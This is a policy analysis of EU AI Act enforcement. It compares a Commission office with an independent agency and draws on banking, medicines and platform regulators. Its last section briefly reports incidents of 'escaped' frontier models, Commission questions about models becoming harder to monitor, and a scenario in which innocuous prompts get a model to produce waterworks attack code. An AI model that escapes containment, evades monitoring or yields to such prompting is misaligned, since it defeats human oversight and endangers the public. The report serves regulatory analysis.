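|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −3, US −4 | EU +2, US −1 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces the rule and the US imposes no tariff, because a tariff would leave the US worse off. If the US convincingly commits itself to a tariff whenever the EU enforces, the EU loses 3 by enforcing and nothing by giving in, so it gives in. If an agency enforces the rule and the commissioners can't stop it, the threat can't prevent enforcement. The US then loses 1 without the tariff and 4 with it, and Bruegel expects it to abandon the tariff eventually.

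This result assumes that the US will give up a commitment that was firm a moment earlier. If it imposes the tariff anyway, the EU ends up with −3, which is worse than giving in. An agency also cannot protect the law itself, because European leaders could still weaken the AI Act to end a trade dispute. Washington's demands have often been about the rules rather than particular cases.

The British experience supports both sides of the argument. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the country's independent communications regulator. Ofcom's independence did not prevent the threat, but it meant the British government could truthfully answer that it had no control over the case, which von der Leyen could not say about the AI Office.

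Studies of other regulators offer modest support for independence. Among those Bruegel reviews, a comparison of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries found that formally independent authorities had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Studies of utility and financial regulators found that independence had either a positive effect or none. In research on antitrust enforcement, the benefit disappeared when governments kept some control in practice. An agency whose budget the Commission could cut every year might therefore gain little from being legally independent.

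An agency could also have the same conflict of interest it was supposed to remove. DIGITAL SME, which argued for an AI agency, wanted it to enforce the rules and also to help small companies find funding and investment. Helping companies in this way would have given the agency its own reason to be lenient towards European developers.

### What speaks for the Commission

The most practical argument for a Commission department is that the Commission can already take binding decisions, while a new agency might take years to set up. The Commission proposed AMLA in July 2021, the law creating it took effect in June 2024, and Bruegel expects it to be fully operational about four years after that. On the same timetable, an AI agency proposed in 2029 would be fully operational around 2036. The EU could save time by transferring the AI Office's staff, as it did when it set up its chemicals agency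 with experts from the Commission's research centre. The Commission could keep enforcing the Act in the meantime, so the delay would postpone the benefits of independence but leave no gap in enforcement.

Cost is a less decisive objection to an agency. AMLA expects to employ slightly more than 400 people to supervise 40 financial groups, or about ten per group. At that ratio, an agency for 15 model developers would need about 150 people, close to the 160 that Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models in any case. Most of the money would go to evaluators, whom the AI Office needs too. An agency would also have to pay for its own management, buildings and administration, but fees could cover some of this. AMLA, for example, charges companies according to their size and risk.

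The Commission also answers to Parliament. If enforcement is too weak, Parliament can question commissioners or force the whole Commission to resign, which takes a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. In November 2025 Parliament's Socialist group reportedly asked for a committee of inquiry into the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. But dismissing the Commission is too drastic a response to one badly handled case. Parliament could also supervise an agency, for instance by approving its chair and holding public hearings.

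The best evidence for a Commission department is the Commission's record in competition law, which shows that a political institution can make decisions that powerful governments dislike. The Commission has enforced competition rules since the 1960s, often against American companies with strong political support. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, despite objections from the US Treasury, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

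However, the Commission's competition department has two advantages over the AI Office. It does not have to promote the industries it investigates, whereas DG CONNECT both funds European AI and enforces the AI Act. It also has decades of court judgments, which make unexplained departures from earlier practice easier to spot. The AI Office does not yet have such a body of cases.

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not, for now, for the AI Act. It argues that the AI rules are changing too fast and that the Commission would lose the experts it needs to revise them. These are reasons to delay creating an agency, not to keep enforcement in the Commission permanently. But AI may keep changing quickly for many years, and the largest cases may come before the rules settle.

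### Five ways to organise enforcement

There are other options besides leaving things as they are and creating a powerful agency. The table compares five designs. The set-up times are rough estimates based on AMLA's timetable and how long EU legislation usually takes.

| Design | Who signs decisions | Legal risk | Set-up time | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI Office | The Commission | Low | None | EU budget |
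| Office with guaranteed autonomy inside the Commission | The Commission for fines and bans; the Office for many investigative steps | Low | Months by Commission decision, two to three years by law | EU budget, ideally with a protected share |
| Advisory agency | The Commission, after the agency's opinion | Low | About four to six years | Mainly EU budget |
| Agency with direct enforcement powers | The agency's board | Moderate, highest for bans on models | About seven years | Fees and EU budget |
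| Network of national authorities | The national authority in charge of the case | Low | At least two to three years | National budgets |

An office with guaranteed autonomy would stay in the Commission, but its director would have a fixed term and nobody could give it instructions on individual cases. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, already investigates this way, but it can only recommend action. An autonomous AI Office would face a similar limit, because the commissioners would still vote on any fine. They take major decisions collectively, and the Court has ruled in competition cases that they cannot delegate a finding of infringement to a single commissioner.

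That vote would be less of a problem if the commissioners had to publish the Office's proposal and their reasons for rejecting it. A president who wanted to spare a company would then have to explain why publicly. Novelli and colleagues ask for clearer rules on the Office's decision-making authority and financial independence, which would fit this design. They also consider turning the Office into a service shared by several EU institutions, like the EU's computer emergency team, but warn that such services mostly play a supporting role and that the Office might lose control over enforcement.

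An advisory agency would employ the evaluators outside the Commission. It would test a model and publish its opinion, and the Commission would decide what to do. This is legally safe, and the advice could strongly influence decisions. Simoncini describes how companies and authorities often find agencies' non-binding guidelines hard to ignore, especially where they have to justify departing from them. But the Commission would still need specialists to understand the advice, so the two bodies would compete for the same few people.

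In their general discussion, Novelli and colleagues prefer a hybrid, with a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies. Later they describe a decentralised agency as potentially more effective than the present Office, because it would have a defined mission, binding powers and more freedom from the Commission's political agenda. They worry about "agency drift", in which an agency pursues a course that conflicts with the Commission's. One remedy is a Commission unit that duplicates some of the agency's expertise, which again requires more evaluators. Research they cite finds that agencies tend to stay close to the department they came from, so a new agency may be more likely to continue its old relationship with the Commission than to drift.

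An agency with enforcement powers is the only one of the five designs that takes the final decision away from both commissioners and national governments. This would work only if its chair were hard to dismiss and its income hard to cut. It also faces the most political resistance. National governments have been more reluctant than Parliament to create such agencies, although ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025.

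A network of national authorities would appeal to Italy, Germany and the other governments that resisted the Omnibus (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*). A foreign government would find it hard to pressure the whole network, because it would have to persuade many authorities instead of one Commission. But it could concentrate on the country that hosts the company, and some national regulators are close to their own governments. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* describes a letter from consumer groups who saw that danger and asked the Commission for independent national authorities. For frontier models, a network would also bring back the shortage of evaluators, in each of the 27 member states.

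Guaranteed autonomy inside the Commission is the best of these options for the next few years. It would address interference in investigations, the kind outsiders find hardest to see, without requiring the EU to recruit a second set of experts. Commissioners could still reject a well-founded case. If they did so repeatedly, or if published reasons showed that trade considerations were influencing decisions, the case for an agency with its own powers would be much stronger.

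### The reviews of 2028 and 2029

The AI Act requires two reviews that could reopen the choice between a Commission department and an independent agency. Under Article 112 as adopted in 2024, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has sufficient powers and whether the EU should upgrade it and give it more resources. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole, including how well the enforcement system works and whether the EU needs an agency to remedy any weaknesses.

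The Commission will write both reports, so it will judge its own department and decide whether to recommend giving up some of its own power. Parliament and the Council will receive the reports, but only the Commission can propose legislation in this field, including a law to create an agency. Parliament could ask for a proposal, but the Commission could decline if it gave reasons.

The timing is also awkward, because the next European elections are due in June 2029. The report on a possible agency will probably come from a Commission in its last months, and a new one will have to decide whether to act on it. The 2028 evaluation is therefore a better moment for a change. By then the Office will have had enforcement powers for two years, and an independent evaluator could compare what its staff proposed with what the commissioners decided. Article 112 does not require this comparison, which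 will be possible only if the Office records its proposals from now on.

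## How other EU bodies divide serious cases from ordinary ones

Legislators who reopen the choice of enforcer in 2028 or 2029 can study four existing EU arrangements. For banks, money laundering, medicines and online platforms, the EU has moved some supervision to a central body and left the rest to national authorities. The table compares them and gives approximate staff numbers.

| | Banks | Money laundering | Medicines | Online platforms |
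|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | European Central Bank (ECB) | Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) | European Medicines Agency (EMA) | European Commission |
| What sends a case there | The bank's size or importance | Business in many countries, and high risk | The type of medicine | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Who decides | The ECB's Governing Council, on a draft from its Supervisory Board | AMLA's Executive Board | The Commission, after EMA's opinion | The Commission |
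| What national authorities keep | Daily supervision of smaller banks | All other firms | Most generic medicines, and inspections | Smaller platforms |
| Who pays | Banks | Financial firms and the EU budget | Mainly drug companies | The largest platforms |
| Staff | More than 1,000 | Just over 400 planned | About 900, plus national experts | More than 100 |

In all four systems, the law sorts companies or products in advance. As under the AI Act, the seriousness of a particular incident rarely decides who handles it. But three of the four let the central body or a national authority step in when the usual supervisor is too slow, and the AI Act mostly lacks such a mechanism.

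### Banks: a list, and a power to add to it

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised banks classed as significant since November 2014. A bank normally counts as significant if it has more than €30 billion in assets, is especially important to a country's economy, does a lot of business across borders, or has asked for money from the euro area's rescue funds. The ECB also supervises the three most significant banks in each participating country, whatever their size.

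The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) counts 112 significant banking groups (820 separate entities) and 2,139 less significant banks. National authorities supervise the less significant banks under the ECB's general oversight, but the ECB grants and withdraws licences for every bank.

The ECB reviews each bank's status once a year and whenever something important changes, according to its *List of supervised banks*. CREDITAS, for example, came under direct supervision on 11 June 2026 after buying control of the MeDirect banks in Malta and Belgium (ECB, *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update*, 2026). In the other direction, the ECB (2025) reclassified Spain's Banco Europeo de Finanzas on 23 October 2025 and handed it to the national authority a month later. A fixed handover date would also suit AI systems that change supervisor because of an acquisition.

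The ECB can also take over supervision of a small bank at any time if it considers this necessary for consistently high standards, either at the national authority's request or after consulting it. In 2019 the Latvian regulator asked the ECB to supervise PNB Banka directly because the bank was in difficulty. The ECB began doing so in April and declared in August that the bank was failing or likely to fail. Four months is not especially fast, but Latvia did not have to handle the case alone, and no one had to establish that PNB Banka was large enough for ECB supervision.

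Under the AI Act, a national authority cannot hand over a similarly difficult case. The right to do so might help a small country with two AI specialists more than another coordination meeting would.

A joint team of ECB staff and national supervisors, led by someone from the ECB, handles the day-to-day supervision of each significant bank. The national members know the local language and law, while the ECB leader is less likely to protect a national champion. The AI Office could use the same arrangement to borrow evaluators from the few countries that have them.

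As part of the teams' work, the ECB started 163 on-site inspections in 2025, 22 of them about information technology, and 77 investigations of the formulas banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Almost 63% of the corrective measures it recorded that year came from these inspections and investigations. That may partly be because inspectors go where they already expect trouble, but it suggests that reviewing paperwork alone would miss many problems. The ECB also began a programme that year in which testers imitate real attackers to probe banks' defences. The AI Office, by contrast, has no power to inspect premises when it is investigating only a model.

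The ECB's decision procedure is relevant to the dispute about political interference. Its Supervisory Board, which includes a representative of each national authority, drafts decisions because the treaties did not allow a new specialist board to take the final decision. A draft takes effect unless the Governing Council, which runs monetary policy, objects within ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Governing Council must give written reasons for any objection.

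A deadline like this inside the Commission would be a useful addition to a duty to publish reasons, because commissioners could not block a fine by never voting on it. But the ECB's rule has a specific basis in EU law, and lawyers would have to find a version that respects the commissioners' duty to decide major cases together.

### Money laundering: reach first, then risk

AMLA will choose the firms it supervises directly in a way that is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a serious case. To be eligible, banks, other financial institutions and their groups must first operate in at least six member states, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA reporting package for selection of entities for direct supervision*. Serving customers abroad counts as operating in a country only if the firm reaches 20,000 customers or €50 million in transactions there, according to Boffa's *How Europe’s 40 directly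 supervised will be decided*.

AMLA then compares the eligible firms' risk of being used for money laundering or terrorist financing. It looks at each firm's customers, products and transactions, and at how well its controls work. A bank with risky customers and excellent controls may therefore be rated less risky than one with ordinary customers and poor controls. AMLA will choose 40 firms this way, as Mondaq's *Direct Supervisory Powers of the New European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* explains. Joint teams will inspect them, and AMLA will be able to fine them.

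National supervisors collect the data used to select firms for direct supervision. AMLA (2026) published instructions for the supervisors in May, and they had until 15 August to gather the data. The selection takes place in 2027, and direct supervision begins on 1 January 2028. AMLA has also drafted rules requiring it and the national supervisors to use the same data and criteria to assess risk. Without these rules, a firm's chance of selection might depend on how strict its home supervisor was.

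AMLA's method would address Germany's complaint that the AI Act divides cases by who developed the model and not by the risk of the system. A poorly tested hiring tool sold in 20 countries could go to the central office, while a start-up's tutoring app could stay with its national authority. However, the method requires a long period of measurement before supervision can start, and AI regulators do not yet have comparable data on thousands of products. AMLA has also not yet begun direct supervision, so nobody knows how well its selection will work.

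For a firm outside the selected group, AMLA can ask the national supervisor to act on serious breaches. If the supervisor does not, AMLA can ask the Commission for permission to take over. This power is narrower than the ECB's, since AMLA can use it only if the national supervisor fails to act and the Commission agrees, but it is still more than the AI Office has when a national authority neglects a dangerous system.

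### Medicines: the agency tests and the Commission signs

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines that companies want to sell across the EU. Companies must use this central route for some medicines, including gene therapies, most biotechnology products, and new substances against cancer, diabetes or HIV. They may also use it for other innovative medicines. National authorities approve most of the rest, including many generics, and inspect factories.

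At EMA, a committee with a member from every national authority writes the scientific opinion on each medicine. Two members lead the assessment, and their national agencies do much of the work in return for a share of the fee. EMA can therefore draw on thousands of specialists it does not employ. A similar arrangement could ease the shortage of AI evaluators, but EMA's relies on national agencies that spent decades building expertise, and few member states have anything similar for frontier models.

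The standard timetable has allowed up to 210 days for EMA's opinion, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions, and 67 days for the Commission's decision. Both periods can be much shorter. In October 2020 EMA began reviewing data on BioNTech and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine before the companies had applied for approval. It recommended the vaccine on 21 December, and the Commission authorised it the same day. An AI evaluator could similarly start testing a model while the developer was still finishing it.

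The Commission usually follows EMA's opinion and must explain any intended departure from it in detail. It can also ask EMA to reconsider. EMA recommended the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in November 2024, but in January 2025 the Commission asked it to consider new safety information, and authorisation came only in April. Because the opinion was public, outsiders could see where the delay arose. No such rule covers the AI Office's recommendations.

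When urgent action is essential, a member state may suspend a centrally authorised medicine on its own territory. It must tell the Commission and EMA by the next working day. The Commission can then impose provisional measures for the whole EU while it prepares a final decision.

Something similar happened in March 2021, when Denmark and then several other countries paused vaccinations with AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots. EMA's safety committee concluded a week after the Danish pause that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Most countries resumed, some only for older people, while Denmark dropped the vaccine. Early national action gave EMA a reason to hurry, but it also meant that neighbouring countries gave different advice. For an AI model that might help attackers, a week of inconsistency seems acceptable if it allows early action.

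### Online platforms: three fines in three years

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent, because the same Commission department, DG CONNECT, enforces it. The Commission alone enforces the additional duties of services above the 45-million-user threshold, and national authorities, called digital services coordinators, supervise smaller services. The coordinator in a company's home country can also enforce the duties that all platforms share against a very large platform, unless the Commission has opened proceedings on the same breach.

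Counting users is simple, but the threshold can be arbitrary. Reddit declared 57.2 million users and Roblox 46.6 million, PPC Land reports, so Roblox could drop out after losing less than 4% of its users. The video site Stripchat dropped out in May 2025, and its additional duties ended four months later, but the Commission continued to investigate its earlier conduct. The Commission's own review found the threshold effective, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a notice by the Polish communications regulator UKE. Several companies disagree. Amazon and Zalando both brought challenges, lost in the General Court and have appealed (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

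A case usually starts with a request for information. The Commission sent about 100 of these in 2024, according to Euronews. After a request, it may open formal proceedings, send preliminary findings and take a decision. Its list of enforcement steps shows 15 sets of proceedings by 24 July 2026, if the two against Facebook and Instagram count once each. The table shows those that had led to a fine or binding commitments by early December, at least in part.

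| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Commitments, August 2024 | 15 weeks |
| AliExpress, part of the case | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 months |
| TikTok's advertising library | February 2024 | Commitments, December 2025 | 21 months |
| X's blue ticks, advertising library and data for researchers | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Almost 2 years |
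| Temu's illegal products | October 2024 | Fine of €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress's illegal products | March 2024 | Fine of €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta's tools for reporting illegal content | April 2024 | Commitments, November 2026 | About 2½ years |

The three fines total €870 million and took about two years on average. Cases continue after a fine. X had to propose a plan for its advertising library and researchers' access, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, two years and seven months after opening the case. Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* reports that X promised, among other things, to shorten a response time of 200 seconds. Temu's plan took five months from the fine, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) says the company then had another four months to produce an interim assessment.

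Other cases are still running, including one against Meta that the Commission opened in April 2024. On 3 December 2026 the Commission sent Meta preliminary findings about scam adverts, many of which used AI-generated images of public figures. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) cites complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators as part of the evidence, so central enforcement still depended partly on people complaining to an office in their own country.

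The Commission's investigation of Grok, the chatbot built into X, is the most relevant to AI. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Commission opened the investigation in January 2026 and had not finished it by early December. Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot enforce the law effectively here, they have little hope with more contested harms. The worry is fair, because establishing that such images are harmful requires no technical testing. The delay must therefore come from the procedure, the evidence about what X did to prevent the images, or the Commission's reluctance to decide.

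The TikTok Lite case shows that the Commission can get results quickly. The app rewarded people for watching videos. When the Commission opened the case, it threatened to order TikTok to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them two days later. But the rewards were a minor feature in a few countries, and TikTok lost little by giving them up. A developer would probably fight much harder for its leading model.

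Companies can also contest a decision after it is made. X has challenged its fine in court, and the US government announced that it would join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. This is a healthier form of pressure than a tariff threat, because the judges will have to give reasons for accepting or rejecting the American arguments.

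### Rating agencies and aircraft

Two more agencies have powers that the four main models lack or use differently. ESMA, the securities authority, has been the EU's only supervisor of credit rating agencies since 2011. These companies judge how likely governments and firms are to repay their debts, and three US-based groups dominate the market. Legislators put the whole industry under central supervision without trying to separate serious cases from minor ones. They took the same approach when they put the Commission in charge of all general-purpose AI models.

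ESMA's fines have been small. It fined Fitch about €5.1 million in 2019 over conflicts of interest and Moody's €3.7 million in 2021. The law fixes a range of fines for each type of breach, which leaves ESMA little discretion and so keeps it within the Court's limits on agencies. An AI agency with similar ranges would be legally safe, but its fines would be negligible for the largest developers. ESMA's stronger sanction is to withdraw the registration that rating agencies need to operate in the EU.

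EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, approves aircraft designs, while national authorities check individual aircraft and supervise most airlines. EASA can also order urgent changes itself. In November 2025 Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer on its A320 aircraft. EASA issued an emergency order the same day that Airbus alerted airlines. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed a fix before they could carry passengers again, and for most of them it was a quick software change.

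EASA relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design turned out to be flawed. After the second crash, in March 2019, EASA grounded the aircraft within two days, a day before the Americans did. It then carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again only in January 2021. An AI Office that accepts developers' test results would similarly depend on safety assessments done by others.

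A member state can also voluntarily transfer some of its supervisory tasks to EASA, and an airline that operates in several countries can ask to be supervised by EASA. The Hungarian airline Wizz Air moved to EASA supervision in 2020. The EU could add a similar option to the AI Act without deciding in advance which cases are serious. Countries that lack the staff would transfer their difficult cases to the AI Office, and the others would keep theirs. The AI Office would need a right to refuse cases, or a larger staff, because governments might also send it cases that are unpopular but not difficult.

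### What companies pay

Companies pay for much of this supervision. Banks pay the ECB more than €600 million a year, with the larger and riskier ones paying most. EMA gets about 90% of its income from fees for assessing and monitoring medicines. Rating agencies pay ESMA according to their turnover, and manufacturers pay EASA for certification.

The Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million to cover its work under the Digital Services Act in 2025, up from €45 million for 2024, according to PYMNTS's *A Drop in the Bucket* (2025). Developers of AI models pay no such fee. The Commission must report the total it charges platforms to Parliament and the Council every year (European Commission, 2025). The fees helped it grow quickly, and Euronews reports that it hired 51 people for this work in 2024.

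A fee for general-purpose models would not have to be large. If each specialist costs €200,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the 160 people that Pour Demain recommends would cost €32 million a year, or about €2.1 million for each of 15 developers.

Dividing the cost of supervision among companies is harder. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* gives the rate for platforms as 0.05% of worldwide net income, but that is the maximum. Because the cap depends on income, a company that makes a loss pays nothing. If the same cap applied to AI developers, Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, could owe up to $50 million, while a developer that spent everything it earned on new data centres would owe nothing, even if its model were equally dangerous. A fee based on turnover or on the computation used in training would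 be fairer.

Meta, TikTok and Google brought five cases against the platform fee. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its user-counting method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error.

Fees could make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees, since it could come to think of them as customers. EMA's critics have made this complaint for years. The risk is greatest if companies can choose their regulator or negotiate the fee. If the law sets the fee and only one body can collect it, an annual budget fight with politicians may threaten the regulator's independence more than the fees would.

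### One dangerous AI model, four procedures

Suppose 60 million people in the EU use an American developer's AI model every month. On a Monday, researchers in Estonia show that, after a few harmless-looking questions, the model writes working programs for taking over the control systems of waterworks. Nobody has used it for an attack yet. Suppose also that each body in the table has the same powers over AI developers as it has, or will have, in its own field.

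| Model | Who acts first | How fast | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | The developer's joint supervisory team | A binding order within days | Withdrawing the developer's licence |
| AMLA | A joint team if the developer is in the selected group, otherwise a national supervisor | Days to weeks, or longer if AMLA has to take over | Restricting the business, and fines |
| EMA | Estonia, then EMA and the Commission | A day in Estonia, perhaps weeks for the EU | Withdrawing the model's authorisation |
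| Digital Services Act | The Commission | Days if the developer gives way, about two years to a fine | A fine of up to 6% of turnover, and daily penalties |

Under the ECB's system, the team would already know whom to call on Monday afternoon. It could draft an order to restrict the AI model, and the Supervisory Board could approve it by Wednesday. The emergency deadline for objections is 48 hours, so the order could bind the developer by Friday. In an urgent case, the ECB can hear the company after adopting the decision.

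The comparison with bank supervision fails first because an AI developer needs no permission to release a model. A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, so its supervisor has years of data on it and can threaten to close it. The ECB can also make a bank hold more capital, which absorbs losses while supervisors work out what went wrong, but a reserve of money would not keep the water running in Tartu. The ECB also supervises banks only in the 21 countries that take part in the banking union, whereas the developer offers its model in all 27 EU countries.

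AMLA's procedure would work almost as well if the developer was one of the selected firms. But AMLA selects firms only every three years, and a developer that released its first important model six months after a selection could release several more generations before the next selection. Until then, a national supervisor would handle the case, probably Ireland's if the developer had its EU office there. AMLA's way of measuring risk would also be hard to apply to AI models. Supervisors can count suspicious transactions from records, but a model's ability to attack waterworks may leave no record until somebody tests for it.

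Under medicines law, the company would have needed approval before release, and a good assessor might have found the problem then. If not, Estonia could suspend the model on its territory on Monday and inform the Commission by Tuesday. EMA would start a review, and the Commission could suspend the model across the EU as soon as it had EMA's opinion.

A medicine, however, keeps the same composition for years, and its maker needs approval for important changes. AI developers update their models every few weeks, and a model might no longer be its company's best by the end of a standard 210-day assessment. Unlike medicines, models also face attackers who keep looking for questions that get round their safeguards, so a clean test result may be out of date within a month. Approval before release therefore makes more sense for a few dangerous capabilities than for every new version.

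With the powers of the Digital Services Act, the Commission could demand information on Monday and threaten interim measures by the end of the week. If the developer reacted as TikTok did over its rewards programme, the dangerous answers might stop within days. If it refused, the Commission could order interim measures and impose daily penalties. The Commission could not take the service offline itself because, as Peers explains, the law allows that only as a last resort and with a court's involvement. The AI Act is stronger here because it lets the Commission itself order a model's withdrawal.

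The threshold of 45 million users is also a poor fit for this danger, because a handful of attackers is enough to cause harm. Under that threshold, the same model with only 50,000 users would be left to the authority in the developer's home EU country. The AI Act avoids this mistake because the Commission's power to supervise models does not depend on how many users they have.

Estonia's power to suspend the product within its own territory would be the easiest part of these four procedures for the AI Act to adopt, because it needs no new agency and few extra staff. To keep 27 authorities from making conflicting decisions, the suspension could lapse after a few weeks unless the Commission confirmed it. The suspension would not protect Estonia's waterworks from an attacker using the same model in another country, so it would be useful mainly for forcing the Commission to decide quickly.

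## What the AI Office has done so far, and with what staff

By 6 December 2026, four months after gaining its powers over general-purpose models, the AI Office had sent formal questions to dozens of companies. The Commission had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines under the AI Act. Two units, with about 70 people in total, do most of the enforcement work.

### Three ways to report a problem

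When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement at the end of July, it listed three channels for reports:

- a complaint tool, through which any person or company can report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises;
- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of models or systems;
- a channel for companies that build systems on another company's model and think its developer has broken the rules.

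The Commission had launched the whistleblower tool by 1 December 2025, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. This was at least eight months before the Office's powers began. During that time, the Office could raise a tip with the company concerned but could not force it to answer.

People who neither work with a developer nor build on its model have no channel designed for complaints that the developer has done too little to stop the model from helping hackers. They could complain about the developer's chatbot instead, or write to the scientific panel's experts and hope that the panel issues a qualified alert. Independent security researchers often find such flaws first, so the Office should give them a channel too.

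### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the Office's powers took effect. This is consistent with Virkkunen's statement in a 26 August Euractiv interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. The other date in circulation, 29 August, is therefore too late.

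There were two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they protect their models, both online and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the total at "dozens" of companies. Most of the known requests in this first round were therefore about copyright, where a breach can be easy to spot, as when a company hasn't published its summary. The number of requests is a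 poor measure of how closely the Office was looking at the gravest risks.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had been in close contact with some for months. A developer that received no request may already have answered the same questions.

Developers answer questions like these by describing their own work, and a good description of a security policy does not prove that anyone follows it. But the Office normally has to request information before it can test a model for compliance, so the August requests may have met a precondition for later evaluations.

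### Questions about the escaped models

The summer's incidents soon became a more urgent subject for the Office. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that providers got their advanced models under control. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, although the research exemption may depend on this.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the requests on 9 October, about eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Office had no power to demand anything for the first week or two of those eleven weeks.

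Uuk relayed details of the Commission's questions in November. The Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These accounts may describe a single round of questions, or an October request and a follow-up.

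According to the European Commission, the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October covered the same subjects, as well as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The panel was only about four months old, so it is encouraging that the Office was already using it in a live case.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

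Opening proceedings would commit the Commission to its view that safety duties apply before a model's release, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law. The companies could contest the Commission's view in their replies and, if the Commission fined them, in court.

The Commission could open these cases without first testing a model. Both companies have already described what their models did, so the dispute is more likely to be about whether they foresaw the danger and contained it properly. Investigators can learn a lot about that from internal risk assessments, security logs and earlier test results. This approach suits a small office, but the office can't search premises, so it depends on the companies to hand over the right documents.

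### 140 people, half of them in enforcement

When the Commission presented the Office in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff (Bonini, 2024, *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*). A year after the launch, the Office had "more than 100 experts" (data.europa.eu, *The European AI Office*). Virkkunen told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller in a reply that it passed 140 before its enforcement powers took effect (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

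The Office has reached its planned size, but the plan predates the AI Omnibus, which gave the Office sole charge of many AI systems. Many of its staff also do other work. Of the six units it had in 2025, four dealt with robotics research, innovation policy, health, and AI for the benefit of society.

The other two units do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other handles the safety of the most advanced models. Together they have about half the Office's staff. They employed 71 people at the start of August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

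Counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. Virkkunen gave a figure of over 40 in her reply to Müller, Stan reported 36 in July, and the number was about 40 in September. Departures or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain the gap. By any of these counts, a little over a quarter of the Office works on the risks that people most often say require a central authority.

The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027, raising the total from 71 to about 111. Many of these may go to new tasks, since the Commission's staffing estimate for the Omnibus implied 38 new posts for supervising AI systems and running the sandbox. The 2027 posts may not be exactly the same ones, but the totals are close, so model supervision may gain few staff from this round of hiring.

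Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos. The focus on cybersecurity makes sense after a summer of break-ins, but it is unclear how many people could judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, since security experts do not usually have that skill.

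The lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. Verification means proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits. This is hard to do for large language models, but a background in it is useful for spotting weak safety claims. Abate's job is to advise on testing models and also on innovation and AI adoption, so even this post combines the Office's two aims.

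Abate, who advises the Office, is also on the Commission's list of scientific panel members. This doesn't breach the rule that panel experts must be independent of AI providers, but an adviser to the Office is badly placed to alert it to risks it has missed. Abate should at least take no part in the panel's decisions on alerts.

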